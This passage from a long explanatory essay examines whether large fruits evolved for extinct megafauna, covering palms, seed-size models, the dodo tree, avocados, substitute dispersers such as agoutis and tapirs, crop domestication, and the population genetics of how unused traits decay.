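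Africa south of the Sahara fits neither side well. It has living elephants and some of the largest palm fruits in the world, but in this analysis the size of its palm fruits followed climate and had no clear relationship with the size of its mammals. But field observations there have found that larger mammals are more likely to eat the larger palm fruits. Comparing whole countries can evidently miss a relationship that exists locally, which is a reason to be cautious about the results from the other continents too.

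Lim and colleagues suspect that palm communities changed after the giants went extinct, mostly because large-fruited species died out and to a lesser extent because fruits shrank. In tropical America the losses were especially severe and relatively recent, so the palms there may not have finished adjusting. A sceptic can read the same figures as a sign that living mammals maintain fruit size, and we cannot tell from a map of the present which reading is right. Either way, the palms outside America offer little support for the idea that fruits commonly outlast their giant dispersers for long.

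### Shade on the forest floor

A large seed may also help a plant for reasons that have little to do with its disperser. Very large animals knock down trees and eat large amounts of leaves, which lets light reach the ground. Without them, the forest grows thicker and its floor gets darker. A seedling from a large seed starts out taller, which helps it compete for light.

Christopher Doughty and colleagues built a computer model of this idea in *Ecosystem engineers alter the evolution of seed size* (2025). It begins just after the extinction of the dinosaurs, on a grid of forest plots with 1-kilogram animals and 0.038-gram seeds. A seedling's height in centimetres is 18.9 + 5.2 ln(*m*), where *m* is the seed's mass in grams, a formula based on measurements of eight tropical tree species. A 0.038-gram seed therefore produces a seedling about 2 centimetres tall, and a 10-gram seed produces one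 about 31 centimetres tall. The taller seedling receives more light and is more likely to survive.

Animals in the model also grow larger over time, and larger animals open the forest more. Once enough light reaches the ground, plants with many small seeds gain an advantage. In the simulations, seed size rose quickly and then levelled off or fell slightly, much as it did in the fossil record outside the tropics. According to Northern Arizona University's *Dinosaurs*, the model also predicts a long-term increase in seed size after the loss of mammoths and other large mammals. If this is right, the extinction of the megafauna gave large seeds a new advantage, so they are not leftovers.

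*Ecosystem engineers alter the evolution of seed size* calls its model "a drastic simplification", and some of the model's rules come close to assuming the result. Nobody has measured how much light dinosaurs let into a forest, so Doughty and colleagues assumed that animals of 10,000 kilograms would open it about as much as light logging did in a Brazilian experiment. They also built the success of small seeds in bright places into the rules. Above the highest of three light levels, for instance, seeds have a 95 per cent chance of becoming twenty times smaller. The darkening itself has some independent support, since carbon isotopes in fossil leaves suggest that light on the forest floor fell by about 19 per cent after the dinosaurs disappeared.

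Even if the mechanism is real, dispersers still limit seed size. A seed in the model fails if it is too big for the local animals to swallow, so darkness can favour larger seeds only up to that limit. Shade also gives a plant a reason to have a large seed, but not a large fruit full of small ones, so it hardly explains the jícaro, though it might explain a rainforest tree with a single huge stone.

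Fossils from before the dinosaurs' extinction complicate the timing. In June 2026, Jaemin Lee and colleagues described in *Science* a fossil forest in New Mexico that volcanic ash buried about 74.6 million years ago. Smithsonian magazine's *Early Flowering Plants May Have Relied on Dinosaurs* reports that of the 77 kinds of fruits and seeds they analysed, 34 per cent were fleshy and only 5 per cent had wings for wind dispersal. The largest were about the size of a grape, according to James Saulsbury, one of the researchers, in *Dinosaurs probably dined upon a variety of fruits and seeds* (Lynch, 2026). Botanists had thought that flowering plants' fruits and seeds were then no bigger than poppy seeds.

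Flowering plants were therefore making fairly large, fleshy fruits some 8 million years before the dinosaurs died out, so such fruits could evolve while giant animals were still alive. The find conflicts less with the link between shade and size, because Saulsbury notes that large fruits tend to occur in moist, dense forests. He also considers the site an unusual forest, so it may not represent the rest of the Cretaceous, the last period of the dinosaurs. Grape-sized fruits are well below the 4-centimetre lower limit for megafaunal fruits, and the fossils do not show which animals ate them.

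### The dodo's tree and the avocado

The most famous story of a plant stranded by an extinction is that of the tambalacoque (*Sideroxylon grandiflorum*), a tree from Mauritius. In 1977 the ecologist Stanley Temple reported in *Science* that only 13 old trees were left, and that no seed appeared to have germinated since the dodo died out in the seventeenth century. He proposed that the seed's thick wall had evolved to withstand a dodo's gizzard, and that the seed could no longer sprout unless a gizzard first wore it down. To test this, he force-fed 17 of the fruit's stones to turkeys. The birds crushed seven, and three of the other ten germinated.

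Temple did not plant untreated stones for comparison, so he could not show that the gizzard had helped the three that germinated. In 1979 A. W. Owadally of the Mauritian forestry service replied that younger trees existed and that foresters had grown seedlings without any bird's help. Mark Witmer and Anthony Cheke reviewed the case in 1991 and also rejected the claim that the seeds need abrasion. Introduced animals that destroy seeds and introduced plants that crowd out seedlings could explain why the tree is rare. Dodos may still have eaten the fruit and carried some of the seeds. The evidence contradicts only the claim that made the story famous, that the tree could not reproduce without dodos.

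The avocado is a more plausible anachronism, but popular accounts often go beyond the evidence. The Marginalian (2013) describes its seed as "anything from a severe digestive hazard to a death sentence" for living animals. But Barlow, whose book the article is about, reports in the Arnold Arboretum's *Anachronistic Fruits and the Ghosts Who Haunt Them* that wild elephants in Africa raid avocado trees in villages and spread the seeds. The Marginalian also dates gomphotheres to between 12 million and 1.6 million years ago, although the Chilean teeth show that some were still alive near the end of the last ice age. This mistake makes the time since the avocado lost its partner seem more than a hundred times longer than it is.

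Human selection is a bigger problem. People have long chosen and planted avocados with more flesh, so the size of a shop-bought fruit is a poor guide to what gomphotheres or ground sloths ate. Botanists would have to measure fruit from wild trees and check that those trees did not descend from old orchards. The cultivated avocado also cannot show what happens to a fruit when selection stops, because growers still plant the trees whose fruit they like, and so select for pulp more reliably than any wild animal could.

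### How to recognise a leftover

Guimarães and colleagues distinguish anachronisms from exapted traits, which evolved for one use and now serve another. An exapted fruit still helps the plant leave offspring, but through animals that had no part in the fruit's origin. In an anachronism, the fruit's traits probably play only a marginal role in dispersal today. Researchers can measure the difference without knowing anything about gomphotheres. Trees of one species vary in fruit size and amount of pulp, and genetic tests can match seedlings to their parents. If trees with more pulp leave more surviving seedlings, selection still maintains the pulp. If they leave the same number as other trees, the pulp is a leftover, and if they leave fewer, selection is already acting against it.

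The jícaro would suit such a study, because making pulp should benefit the trees in stands with horses and waste their resources in stands without them. Confirming this would still not show which animal first favoured the pulp. Researchers would also have to follow the seedlings for many years, since a tree that does well as a sapling may die before it bears fruit.

Each part of the fruit needs its own test. Researchers could test the shell by checking whether squirrels destroy more seeds in thin-shelled fruits than in thick-shelled ones. They could also grow large and small seeds of the same species in deep shade and in bright light to see whether shade alone is enough to maintain seed size.

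Old seeds and fruits from lake mud or dry caves could show directly whether these traits have changed. If the traits are leftovers that put the plant at a disadvantage, they should have shrunk since the megafauna disappeared. If the shade hypothesis is right, the seeds of forest trees should have started to get larger. A lack of change would be much harder to interpret, because over one or two hundred generations a trait that selection maintains may look the same as one that is decaying very slowly.

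## How plants that lost their dispersers have survived, and which are dying out

Whatever made these fruits large, the trees that bear them have lasted some 10,000 years without giant animals. Guimarães and colleagues think most species survived through a mixture of dispersal by smaller animals, floods, gravity and people, and regrowth from damaged trees. A gomphothere could move huge numbers of seeds and drop them kilometres from the parent. Each substitute does only part of this, and how long a plant can last depends on which part is missing.

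### Rodents that rob each other

Agoutis and some other rodents bury fruits and seeds in many separate, shallow holes, a habit called scatter-hoarding. *Predators and dispersers* explains that they usually store more than they need and forget or neglect some of it. Seeds left in the soil can then sprout.

Biologists had considered rodents poor seed dispersers. In *Thieving rodents as substitute dispersers of megafaunal seeds*, Jansen, Hirsch and colleagues (2012) tested this by attaching miniature radio transmitters to large seeds on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. The transmitters let them follow seeds between hiding places, check whether squirrels had taken them up trees, and find them in the burrows of spiny rats. Agoutis steal seeds from each other's stores and bury them elsewhere, so several short trips can add up to a long one. About 35 per cent of the seeds that agoutis dispersed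 travelled more than 100 metres.

A seed carried a hundred metres is well clear of its parent's shade and of the beetles and rodents that gather there, but it rarely reaches another patch of forest. Results from the island may also overstate how well agoutis disperse seeds elsewhere. *Megafauna extinction, tree species range reduction, and carbon storage in Amazonian forests* (Doughty, Wolf and colleagues, 2016) notes that agoutis are unusually numerous there. Where fewer agoutis steal seeds, the seeds probably move less often.

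The Smithsonian's release *Have thieving rodents saved tropical trees* (2012) suggests that agoutis may have saved these species from extinction. The tracking makes this plausible, but it covers only the present, not the last 10,000 years. Agoutis probably also buried these seeds while gomphotheres were alive, as they do in Janzen and Martin's imagined palm grove. If so, the trees kept a minor partner after the extinction rather than gaining a new one.

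### Tapirs, livestock and macaws

The lowland tapir, the largest fruit-eater left in South America, comes closest to the extinct giants as a seed disperser because it swallows large seeds whole, but how many of those seeds survive is less clear. Doughty and colleagues cite studies in which Asian tapirs dispersed fewer large seeds than elephants did and killed most of those they swallowed, although American tapirs seem to be better dispersers.

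Horses, cattle and pigs can eat far more fruit than the remaining wild animals do, but the trees had already survived for thousands of years before Europeans brought livestock.

Whether an animal disperses a plant's seeds depends as much on how it digests them as on whether it eats them. Spengler (2019), in *Origins of the Apple*, notes that ruminants such as cattle and deer digest their food twice and seldom pass living seeds more than 2 millimetres across. Horses and tapirs, which have simpler stomachs, are much more likely to disperse large seeds. However, he also cites work showing that some deer disperse certain trees with dry pods.

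Parrots also carry seeds. Baños-Villalba and colleagues recorded three macaw species dispersing motacú palm seeds 204 times in the Beni region of Bolivia. The blue-throated macaw, which accounted for 54 of these dispersals, is critically endangered, so the palm could lose a substitute disperser too.

### Floods, gravity and regrowth

In the Pantanal, most plants with megafaunal fruits now depend on seasonal floods, helped by the occasional tapir, cow or feral pig. Floods can move seeds that are too heavy for most birds, which may be one reason such plants are so common there. But water carries seeds downstream to other wet ground, not uphill or across a watershed. Gravity is even less effective, because a fruit that rolls down a slope usually stops close to its parent.

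Dispersing seeds only a short distance does little harm to some plants. Guimarães and colleagues give the example of *Attalea speciosa*, a palm whose seeds are so well protected that they can survive beneath the parent. The seedlings must still compete with the adult for light.

Other trees can go a long time without seedlings. Among the megafaunal species that Guimarães and colleagues studied, 84 per cent resprout vigorously or spread by shoots. Many tropical trees with small fruits also resprout, so this figure would be more informative alongside the rate for those trees. A tree that regrows from its stump keeps its place in the forest, and a tree that lives for centuries needs only one successful seedling to replace itself. Neither resprouting nor long life helps the species colonise new ground, and a shoot has the same genes as the tree it grew from.

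The trees' genes may already show the lack of seed movement. Guimarães and colleagues cite four South American tree species with megafaunal fruits, including *Caryocar brasiliensis*. Within each species, each population has moderate genetic diversity but differs strongly from the others, as expected if few seeds travel between them. But ice-age climate changes that broke up the forests could have left a similar pattern, and telling the two causes apart would require comparing these trees with ones that kept their dispersers.

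### Gourds, apples and people

People can carry seeds across mountains and seas, and they clear ground where seedlings can grow. Guimarães and colleagues found that people use megafaunal fruits more when the fruits are heavy and have many seeds, and that species with many seeds per fruit have wider ranges. People may have spread these plants, but small seeds also pass more easily through small animals, which could explain the wide ranges without human help.

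The case for rescue by people is strongest for *Cucurbita*, the genus of squashes, pumpkins and some gourds. Kistler, Newsom and colleagues (2015), in *Gourds and squashes (Cucurbita spp.) adapted to megafaunal extinction and ecological anachronism*, note that the wild fruits are too bitter for people and other living mammals. They examined mammals' bitter-taste receptor genes and argue that the bitter compounds would have put off large animals less than small ones. According to *Exaptation Traits for Megafaunal Mutualisms as a Factor in Plant Domestication*, they also compared DNA from 91 ancient and modern plants, wild and domesticated, and concluded that the wild populations had broken up because they had lost their large dispersers.

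Herds of large animals also helped wild gourds, which grow on disturbed soil, by keeping the landscape patchy and open. Kistler and colleagues argue that thicker vegetation probably crowded the gourds out once the herds had gone.

People then carried the seeds and provided the open ground, perhaps without meaning to. *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* suggests that hunter-gatherers dropped the seeds of wild gourds around their camps, and new stands grew there. *Trans–Holocene Bayesian chronology for tree and field crop use from El Gigante* reports squashes and bottle gourds in deposits about 11,000 years old at El Gigante, a rock shelter in Honduras. The large animals disappeared at around that time, so gourds in some places may have gone only briefly without a disperser.

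People domesticated five species of *Cucurbita*, and farmers now harvest about 24 million tonnes of squashes and pumpkins a year, according to *The domestication of Cucurbita argyrosperma*. But several of the crops' wild ancestors are scarce or unknown in the wild. The rescued plants have lost their bitterness and seed dormancy, and their fruits have grown larger. Warming at the end of the ice age altered vegetation around the time of the extinctions, so it is hard to say how much of the wild gourds' decline was due to the loss of the animals.

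Spengler extends the argument to other crops. He proposes that large animals selected for big, sugary fruits long before farming began, so people found trees that already bore the fruit they wanted. Wild apples in the Tian Shan mountains of Central Asia can reach 8 centimetres across, as large as some cultivated ones.

In Spengler's account, the loss of dispersers also made the trees easier to domesticate. Populations that no longer exchanged seeds grew apart genetically. When people carried apples across Eurasia, these populations met and produced hybrids. Some had larger fruits, and growers preserved them by grafting. Spengler estimates that this took fewer than 100 generations, whereas in recent theories of cereal domestication the first trait took two to three thousand generations to become established.

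*Exaptation Traits for Megafaunal Mutualisms as a Factor in Plant Domestication* (Spengler et al.) offers the oak as a contrasting case. People on three continents gathered acorns for thousands of years but never domesticated the oak, supposedly because squirrels were still dispersing its seeds well. Similarly, few small berries dispersed by birds, apart from the grape, became crops before deliberate breeding.

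These examples fit the theory, but they have simpler explanations. People tend to prefer large, sweet fruits, whether or not wild animals still disperse them, and oaks take a long time to mature, as the article acknowledges. The evidence is therefore stronger that megafaunal fruits made good crops than that losing their dispersers helped make them crops. Domestication also doesn't help trees whose fruit people don't want.

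### Shorter journeys

Nearly all the wild substitutes seem to carry seeds shorter distances than the giants did. *Pleistocene megafaunal extinctions and the functional loss of long-distance seed-dispersal services* (Pires, Guimarães and colleagues, 2017) estimates the difference with a simulation that bases each mammal's gut capacity, digestion time and daily walking distance on its body mass. A simulated animal eats at one tree, wanders at random, and drops each seed after a time drawn from the range expected for its size.

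Pires and colleagues simulated how far seeds travel when swallowed by the large mammals known from five regions of South America during the ice age, and by those living in the Pantanal today. More than 40 per cent of swallowed seeds travelled over 1,000 metres in the ice-age regions, compared with about 5 per cent in today's Pantanal. The farthest 5 per cent of journeys, which they defined as long-distance dispersal, had become at least two-thirds shorter.

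The comparison probably understates the loss elsewhere, because the Pantanal has an unusually rich set of mammals. The simulated distances for the largest animals are also similar to those measured for elephants. But Pires and colleagues had to assume that all the animals damaged seeds equally, and they counted only seeds carried in mammals' guts, leaving out those stored by rodents or carried by birds.

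Birds could do much to replace the lost dispersers of large seeds. Stevenson, Cardona and colleagues (2021), in *Oilbirds disperse large seeds at longer distance than extinct megafauna*, put GPS trackers on oilbirds, nocturnal fruit-eaters of northern South America. The birds carried seeds an average of 10.1 kilometres and as far as 47.6 kilometres. But the widest seed they dispersed was 29 millimetres across, smaller than the largest seeds megafauna dispersed, and oilbirds often roost in caves, where a dropped seed cannot become a tree.

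How far seeds travel matters most when the climate changes. Roland Kays, a co-author of the agouti study, says in an NC State release that a forest can move into new areas only if something moves its seeds there. A tree whose seeds travel 100 metres per generation may do well for thousands of years and then fail to keep up when its habitat shifts.

### Where the figure of 25,000 years comes from

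If shorter seed journeys harm these trees, their ranges should be smaller than those of other trees. Doughty and colleagues compared 63 South American tree species that probably relied on megafauna, defined as animals of at least 44 kilograms, with 194 species that other animals disperse. They measured each species' range by drawing the smallest possible outline around its recorded locations. The ranges of the megafaunal species were 26 per cent smaller on average.

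This fits the prediction, but it compares two groups of tree species today, not the same species before and after the extinction, so the megafaunal species may always have had smaller ranges. Among the 194 other species, those with larger seeds also tended to have slightly smaller ranges, so seed size may affect range even when a tree's dispersers are still alive. The result also depends on identifying the megafaunal species correctly, and a stricter list contained only six, too few for a useful comparison.

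Doughty and colleagues then simulated the decline of a single species with 2-gram seeds. Its trees stand on a grid and live 100 years on average. When a tree dies, the species can fill the gap only if one of its seeds gets there. Removing the megafauna cuts the average distance seeds travel from 5 kilometres to 1. After 10,000 years, the species has lost about 31 per cent of its range and 54 per cent of its trees. The number of trees falls faster than the range because the survivors stand in clumps, and a few outlying clumps can keep the range large.

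Onstein, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *To adapt or go extinct*, write that plants with fairly large seeds may take more than 25,000 years to die out after losing their dispersers. They cite a simulation by Doughty and colleagues, not fossils or an observed extinction. Doughty and colleagues extended the simulation to 50,000 years and ran it five times. On average, the species died out after 26,600 years, with a standard error of 390 years.

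That small error reflects only chance variation between runs, not uncertainty about the assumptions, and Doughty and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on those assumptions. For an animal the size of a forest elephant, their dispersal formula puts 51 per cent of seeds more than 5 kilometres from the parent, whereas a field study in the Congo found 31 per cent. If the formula exaggerates how far the giants carried seeds, the simulation overstates what the trees lost. It also leaves out birds and the evolution of smaller seeds, either of which could delay or prevent extinction.

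The length of the decline also depends heavily on the assumed lifespan, because seeds in the simulation can establish only when a tree dies. The 26,600 years equal 266 tree lifetimes of 100 years each. If trees lived 500 years, the upper end of Janzen and Martin's range, the same decline would take about 133,000 years. The simulation is therefore better evidence that extinction can be very slow than of how many years it takes.

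If the simulation is broadly right, many of these trees carry an extinction debt, meaning they are on course to die out, and less than half the time that will take has passed. But a population can also shrink and then settle at a lower level, as Janzen and Martin expected. Guimarães and colleagues cite other simulations in which limited dispersal lets such trees persist locally for a long time. To tell which outcome a real species faces, we would need to know whether enough seedlings survive to replace the adults that die.

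### Palms that died out and palms that shrank their fruits

Onstein and colleagues looked for past extinctions in the family tree of palms. They had fruit lengths for 1,834 species, and 227 of these (12 per cent) have fruits at least 4 centimetres long. Their statistical model estimates how often large-fruited and small-fruited lineages split, died out or switched from one size to the other, and allows these rates to change at a chosen date. They ran it with eight different dates, from 25 million to 500,000 years ago.

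In the Americas, large-fruited palms died out at about ten times the rate of small-fruited ones over the last 500,000 years. In the Old World, extinction rates did not change, but palms increasingly switched from large fruits to small ones, and these switches are now more than 100 times as frequent as the reverse. There is only weak evidence that Old World palms adapted to the loss of their dispersers, and only weak evidence that American palms died out instead.

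Because the family tree includes only living species, researchers have to infer extinctions from the timing of the surviving branches. Young species have had less time to die out than old ones, so a high extinction rate leaves a surplus of recent branches. A recent burst of new species can leave a similar surplus. The biologist Daniel Rabosky argued in 2010 against estimating extinction rates from such trees.

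Onstein and colleagues tested their method by giving the palms an imaginary trait that had no effect on survival. When the trait switched at the rates estimated for real fruit size, the model showed a rise in extinction like the one in the real data. This false rise disappeared only when the trait switched far more often than palm fruits seem to. They accept that the shape of the family tree may explain part of their result, and they advise caution. The rise in Old World switches is more reliable, because no imaginary trait produced it.

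The timing also makes it hard to blame the palm extinctions on the loss of large fruit-eaters. The extinction rate began to rise around 2.6 million years ago, but South America's large fruit-eaters disappeared only 14,000 to 7,000 years ago, so they have been absent for less than 3 per cent of the last 500,000 years. Onstein and colleagues attribute the extinctions to repeated climate changes and fragmented forests as well as to the loss of animals. Spengler cites their result as evidence of palm extinctions during the Holocene, roughly the last 11,700 years, but the analysis cannot isolate such a short period.

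Old World palms may have had a different reason to change. About 95 per cent of the species studied there live in the Indo-Pacific region, where sea levels rose and fell and where pigeons, hornbills and fruit bats could carry small fruits between islands. Onstein and colleagues' later study, which found that switches to small fruits were rare, treated the last 40 million years as one period and so could have missed a recent change. If the Old World result is right, palms can lose large fruits when small ones bring a clear advantage. The result does not show how quickly palms lose large fruits that are merely useless. American palms can change too, since the seeds of one Brazilian species shrank rapidly.

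### Unchanged fruit on a disappearing tree

In the simulation by Doughty and colleagues, every tree has 2-gram seeds throughout, so measuring the seeds would show no change even as the species died out. The fixed seed size is an assumption, but real trees can decline in a similar way. If a species shrinks from 1,000 trees to 460 and the losses are unrelated to fruit size, its average fruit size stays the same.

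Decline can help preserve the trait. Fruit evolves as new generations replace old ones, so it can change little in a stand of ancient trees with hardly any seedlings. Regrowth from stumps also preserves the trait, because each new trunk bears the same kind of fruit as the old one. Fruit may therefore have stayed the same only because too few young trees have grown up for it to evolve.

Botanists who study a whole forest can mistake extinction for trait decay, because average fruit size also falls when the species with the largest fruits die out. To measure trait decay, they need to follow one species through time and count its trees as well as measure their fruit.

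The plants most at risk are probably those that have one or a few very large seeds, grow away from floodplains in places without tapirs or other large animals, and give people little reason to plant them. In central Chile, which has lost most of its possible substitute dispersers, 40 per cent of species with megafaunal fruits are threatened. In Madagascar, trees that giant lemurs probably dispersed are losing range and cannot colonise new areas without human help, according to *Exaptation Traits for Megafaunal Mutualisms as a Factor in Plant Domestication*. Botanists presume that the peach's wild ancestor, once widespread in northern China, is extinct, though people grow its descendants in orchards around the world.

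## How a trait decays when selection stops maintaining it

How much a fruit could change in 10,000 years depends on what drives the decay. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) reviews field studies and reports that most of those that tested for selection against a useless trait found it. Some traits had disappeared quickly and in large steps. These findings contradict what most biologists assumed until the late 1990s, that a useless trait is neutral and fades slowly as mutations build up. Researchers may have looked mainly at traits they expected to be harmful, so the true share of useless traits that are selected against could be lower.

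In their account, selection on a trait is the sum of many pressures. An extinction removes one of them, and what happens next depends on the others. Suppose gomphotheres kept a tree's fruit at about 10 centimetres across. After they die out, smaller fruits might do as well as large ones, while even larger ones would still waste sugar, so the average size could drift downwards by chance. If tapirs or floods still favour the old size, but more weakly, the average stays the same and fruit sizes vary more around it. If the best size is now smaller, selection shrinks the fruit towards that size, and only in this case should decay be fast.

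### Mutations that nothing removes

Once good fruit no longer brings any advantage, selection stops removing the mutations that damage it. If making the fruit is no disadvantage either, these mutations are neutral, and their frequency changes by chance, a process called genetic drift. Most disappear, but a few eventually spread to every tree, and geneticists then call them fixed.

The rate at which this happens is easy to derive. Let *u* be the chance that one copy of a gene the fruit needs mutates into a useless form in one generation. A population of *N* trees with two copies each produces about 2*Nu* new damaged copies per generation. A neutral copy is no more or less likely than any other to become the ancestor of all later copies, so its chance of becoming fixed is 1/(2*N*). The rate of fixed losses is therefore

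2*Nu* × 1/(2*N*) = *u*

Once selection stops maintaining a trait, population size doesn't affect the rate at which mutations that disable it become fixed, because a larger population produces more of these mutations but gives each a smaller chance of fixation. Lanfear (2014) describes this result as surprisingly robust. On average, a loss takes about 1/*u* generations to become fixed, where *u* is the rate of such mutations per generation.

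If *u* is, say, one in a million, the expected wait is a million generations. Over the 100 to 200 generations that some tropical trees have had since the extinctions, the chance of losing the gene is at most about 200 in a million. Even this is too high, because a neutral mutation that becomes fixed takes about 4*N* generations to do so, which is 40,000 generations in a population of 10,000 trees.

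Duplicate genes offer a rough check on how fast an unneeded gene decays, because an organism with two copies of a gene can often do without one. Lynch and Conery (2000), in *The evolutionary fate and consequences of duplicate genes*, found that mutations silence the vast majority of duplicates within a few million years. BioNumbers lists an average of about 4 million years for animals (*Average time before silencing of one duplicate gene pair member in animals*). Silencing would presumably take longer in trees with a new generation every 50 to 100 years.

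The 0.0002 figure applies to a single gene, but a fruit depends on many. If damage to any one of 100 genes would spoil the pulp, the chance of losing good pulp rises to about 2 per cent. A trait that depends on many genes can also get slightly worse long before any mutation becomes fixed. Lahti and colleagues cite a study of trembling aspen, a tree that spreads by shoots and so can survive for a long time without working pollen. Older clones had less viable pollen, and the difference implied that sexual fitness falls by 0.01 to 0.1 per cent a year. Over 10,000 years, the slower rate would leave 37 per cent of the original fitness, and the faster one almost nothing.

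If fruit decayed at that pace, neutral mutations alone could have altered it by now. But pollen may be an unusually fragile trait, and this calculation extends the measured rate over a very long time. In a similar study of wild radish, sexual function became more variable over nine generations, but its average did not fall significantly.

### Selection against a trait that only costs

A useless trait decays much faster if it burdens the organism. Lahti and colleagues separate constitutive costs, which an organism bears wherever it lives, from contingent costs, which depend on its surroundings. The sugar in fruit pulp is a constitutive cost. Trees also had this cost while gomphotheres were alive, but the animals more than made up for it by carrying seeds.

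Rotting jícaro pulp kills the seeds, but this did not happen when large animals ate the pulp soon after it ripened. The extinction of those animals therefore removed the pulp's benefit and also made it harmful.

Animal and plant breeders use a simple formula to predict how fast selection changes an average:

*R* = *h*²*S*

Here *S*, the selection differential, is the trait's average among the trees that become parents, weighted by their number of surviving offspring, minus its average among all trees. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation among trees that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. *R* is the resulting change in the average from one generation to the next. *R* and *S* are conveniently measured in standard deviations, a unit of spread. For many traits, about two thirds of individuals lie within one standard deviation of the average.

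Suppose fruit size has a heritability of 0.3 and a selection differential of −0.05 standard deviations. Both numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a megafaunal fruit. The differential means roughly that a tree whose fruits are one standard deviation larger than average leaves 5 per cent fewer surviving offspring. Average fruit size then falls by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 standard deviations per generation, which is too little for a botanist to notice, but after 150 generations it has fallen by 2.25 standard deviations.

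The average tree would then bear fruit of a size that only about one tree in 80 bore at the start. If the standard deviation were a fifth of the average weight, a 415-gram jícaro fruit would shrink to about 230 grams. A disadvantage too small to detect in most field studies could therefore nearly halve the fruit's weight in the time since the megafauna disappeared.

The result depends on how one counts generations. Over Janzen and Martin's 20 to 100 tree lifetimes, the fall would be only 0.3 to 1.5 standard deviations. Trees start reproducing long before they die, so generations are shorter than lifetimes, and this count probably understates the number of generations available for change. A fall of 0.3 standard deviations would be hard to detect even with ice-age fruit for comparison.

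The formula also assumes that heritability and selection stay constant. Real populations often change less than it predicts. *The Missing Response to Selection in the Wild* (Pujol, Blanchet and Charmantier, 2018) examines this problem. One possible reason is that some mechanisms limit the heritable variation available to selection over short periods.

### What it means if the fruits stayed large

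The formula can also estimate past selection from the change in a trait. If a tree species' fruit has shrunk by at most half a standard deviation in 150 generations, and the heritability of fruit size was 0.3, the selection differential averaged at most about 0.011 standard deviations per generation. A tree with fruit one standard deviation larger than average would then have left at most about 1 per cent fewer offspring than an average tree.

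Selection could have been stronger if fruit size had little heritable variation. With a heritability of 0.05 and the original differential of −0.05, average fruit size falls by less than 0.4 standard deviations in 150 generations. Large fruit may also have kept a benefit that offset most of the disadvantage of its size, such as protection from seed-eaters or help from substitute dispersers. So fruits that stayed large must have faced very weak net selection against size, lacked heritable variation, or kept some benefit, but which of these applies can't be determined from fruit size alone.

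It is also uncertain whether the fruits stayed the same size. Today's jícaro may be a shrunken version of a larger ice-age fruit. A tree whose fruit shrank from 6 centimetres to 3 no longer meets the usual definition of a megafaunal fruit, so lists of megafaunal fruits favour species that changed little and cannot show how often fruits shrank after the extinctions.

### What slows decay and what speeds it

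Many genes affect more than one trait, which biologists call pleiotropy. If a gene that enlarges the fruit also helps the tree grow strong roots, a mutation that breaks it will harm the tree even when no animal eats the fruit. Lahti and colleagues call this buttressing pleiotropy, because the useful trait supports the useless one. They expected it to be common in behaviour, where many activities share the same nerves and hormones, but knew of no direct demonstration in a natural population.

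Genetic studies make it plausible that a gene can outlast its original role if it has another use. Dodder, a parasitic plant, takes sugar from its hosts, yet selection still strongly removes damaging mutations from its photosynthesis genes, so they presumably do something useful. *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits* (Forni, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vitamin C, which humans and many other primates cannot make because mutation has broken the gene for the last step. The genes for the earlier steps are intact because the body needs them for other processes.

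Pleiotropy can also speed decay. In the Mexican cavefish, stronger activity of one signalling gene produces more taste buds but makes the eye lens degenerate. If fish with more taste buds find more food in the dark, selection for taste will also remove the eyes.

A trait's disadvantages may shrink over time, because later mutations can offset its side effects. In a New England population of potato beetles, one of several disadvantages of insecticide resistance declined between 1999 and 2005, apparently for this reason. A trait that has been useful for millions of years has had more time for this to happen. But mutations could reduce the burden of producing sugary fruit only to a limited extent, because the tree must still make the sugar.

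Occasional use can also maintain a trait. In the example above, each generation without a disperser has a selection differential of −0.05. Nine such generations total −0.45, so a tenth with a differential of +0.45 would cancel them if heritability stays the same. A herd that occasionally passed through could preserve a fruit that rots in most years. For long-lived trees, a few good years per century might be enough if seedlings from those years survive.

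Some organisms avoid most of the burden of a trait by producing it only when they need it. Moose that grow up without predators are less watchful, but mothers quickly become more watchful after losing calves to returning wolves. Parasitoid wasps have larvae that feed on other insects, and according to Forni and colleagues, at least one species makes fat when its host is lean and stops when its host is fatty. Biologists had thought that most parasitoid wasps lost the ability to make fat more than 200 million years ago. Selection cannot act directly on a trait while it is switched off, so the ability can last much longer than one the animal always uses. Fruit trees cannot do this because they must make the pulp before any animal arrives.

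Lahti and colleagues expected behaviour to outlast body parts for this reason, and they cite supporting studies of sticklebacks, lizards, weaverbirds and ground squirrels. Village weaverbirds on islands without cuckoos kept the ability to recognise a foreign egg, but their own eggs became less distinctive and less uniform, so they had fewer chances to use it. If cuckoos returned, the ability would provide much less benefit than it once did.

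Decay can be sudden when a single mutation has a large effect. Some wild fruit flies lost a dark spot on their wings through only two to seven changes in the DNA that controls one gene. Complex organs usually take longer to decay, and decay may stop partway. Lahti and colleagues suggest that a trait can shrink until losing any more of it would harm the organism more than keeping the rest. A fruit with a 4-centimetre stone, for example, cannot become much smaller unless its seed does, and a smaller seed may produce a weaker seedling.

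### When chance outweighs selection

In a small population, drift can overwhelm selection. As a rule of thumb, a mutation is nearly neutral when its advantage or disadvantage is smaller than 1/(2*N*ₑ). *N*ₑ is the effective population size, the number of equally successful parents that would produce the same amount of drift. It is usually well below the number of trees, because a few trees leave most of the seedlings. A mutation with a 5 per cent advantage is nearly neutral only if the effective size is below about 10, but for a 0.1 per cent advantage the limit is about 500.

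Small populations also lose genetic variation through drift, which removes a fraction 1/(2*N*ₑ) of it in each generation, or 1 per cent at an effective size of 50. After 150 generations, only 22 per cent of the original variation remains, apart from what new mutations add. In the earlier example, this would cut the expected fall in fruit size from 2.25 to about 1.2 standard deviations. Drift would also typically move the average by about 0.7 standard deviations in either direction.

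If the jícaro survived the years without horses in small patches, as Janzen and Martin supposed, isolation could have helped preserve its fruit. But drift alone doesn't explain large fruits in dozens of unrelated species well, because chance should have made the fruit smaller about as often as larger. Small patches are also more likely to die out before their fruit has time to change.

Population size also matters in another way if a tree needs one rare mutation to stop making useless pulp. Suppose the mutation arises once per million gene copies and a tree with one copy leaves 5 per cent more offspring. Even a helpful mutation is usually lost by chance while it is rare, and its probability of surviving is about twice its advantage, or 10 per cent. A population of 10,000 trees, with 20,000 gene copies, would wait about 500 generations for a mutation that succeeds, while a million trees would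 wait about five. In a rare species, the mutation may not yet have arisen, even though making less pulp would help the tree.

### Whether a lost trait can return

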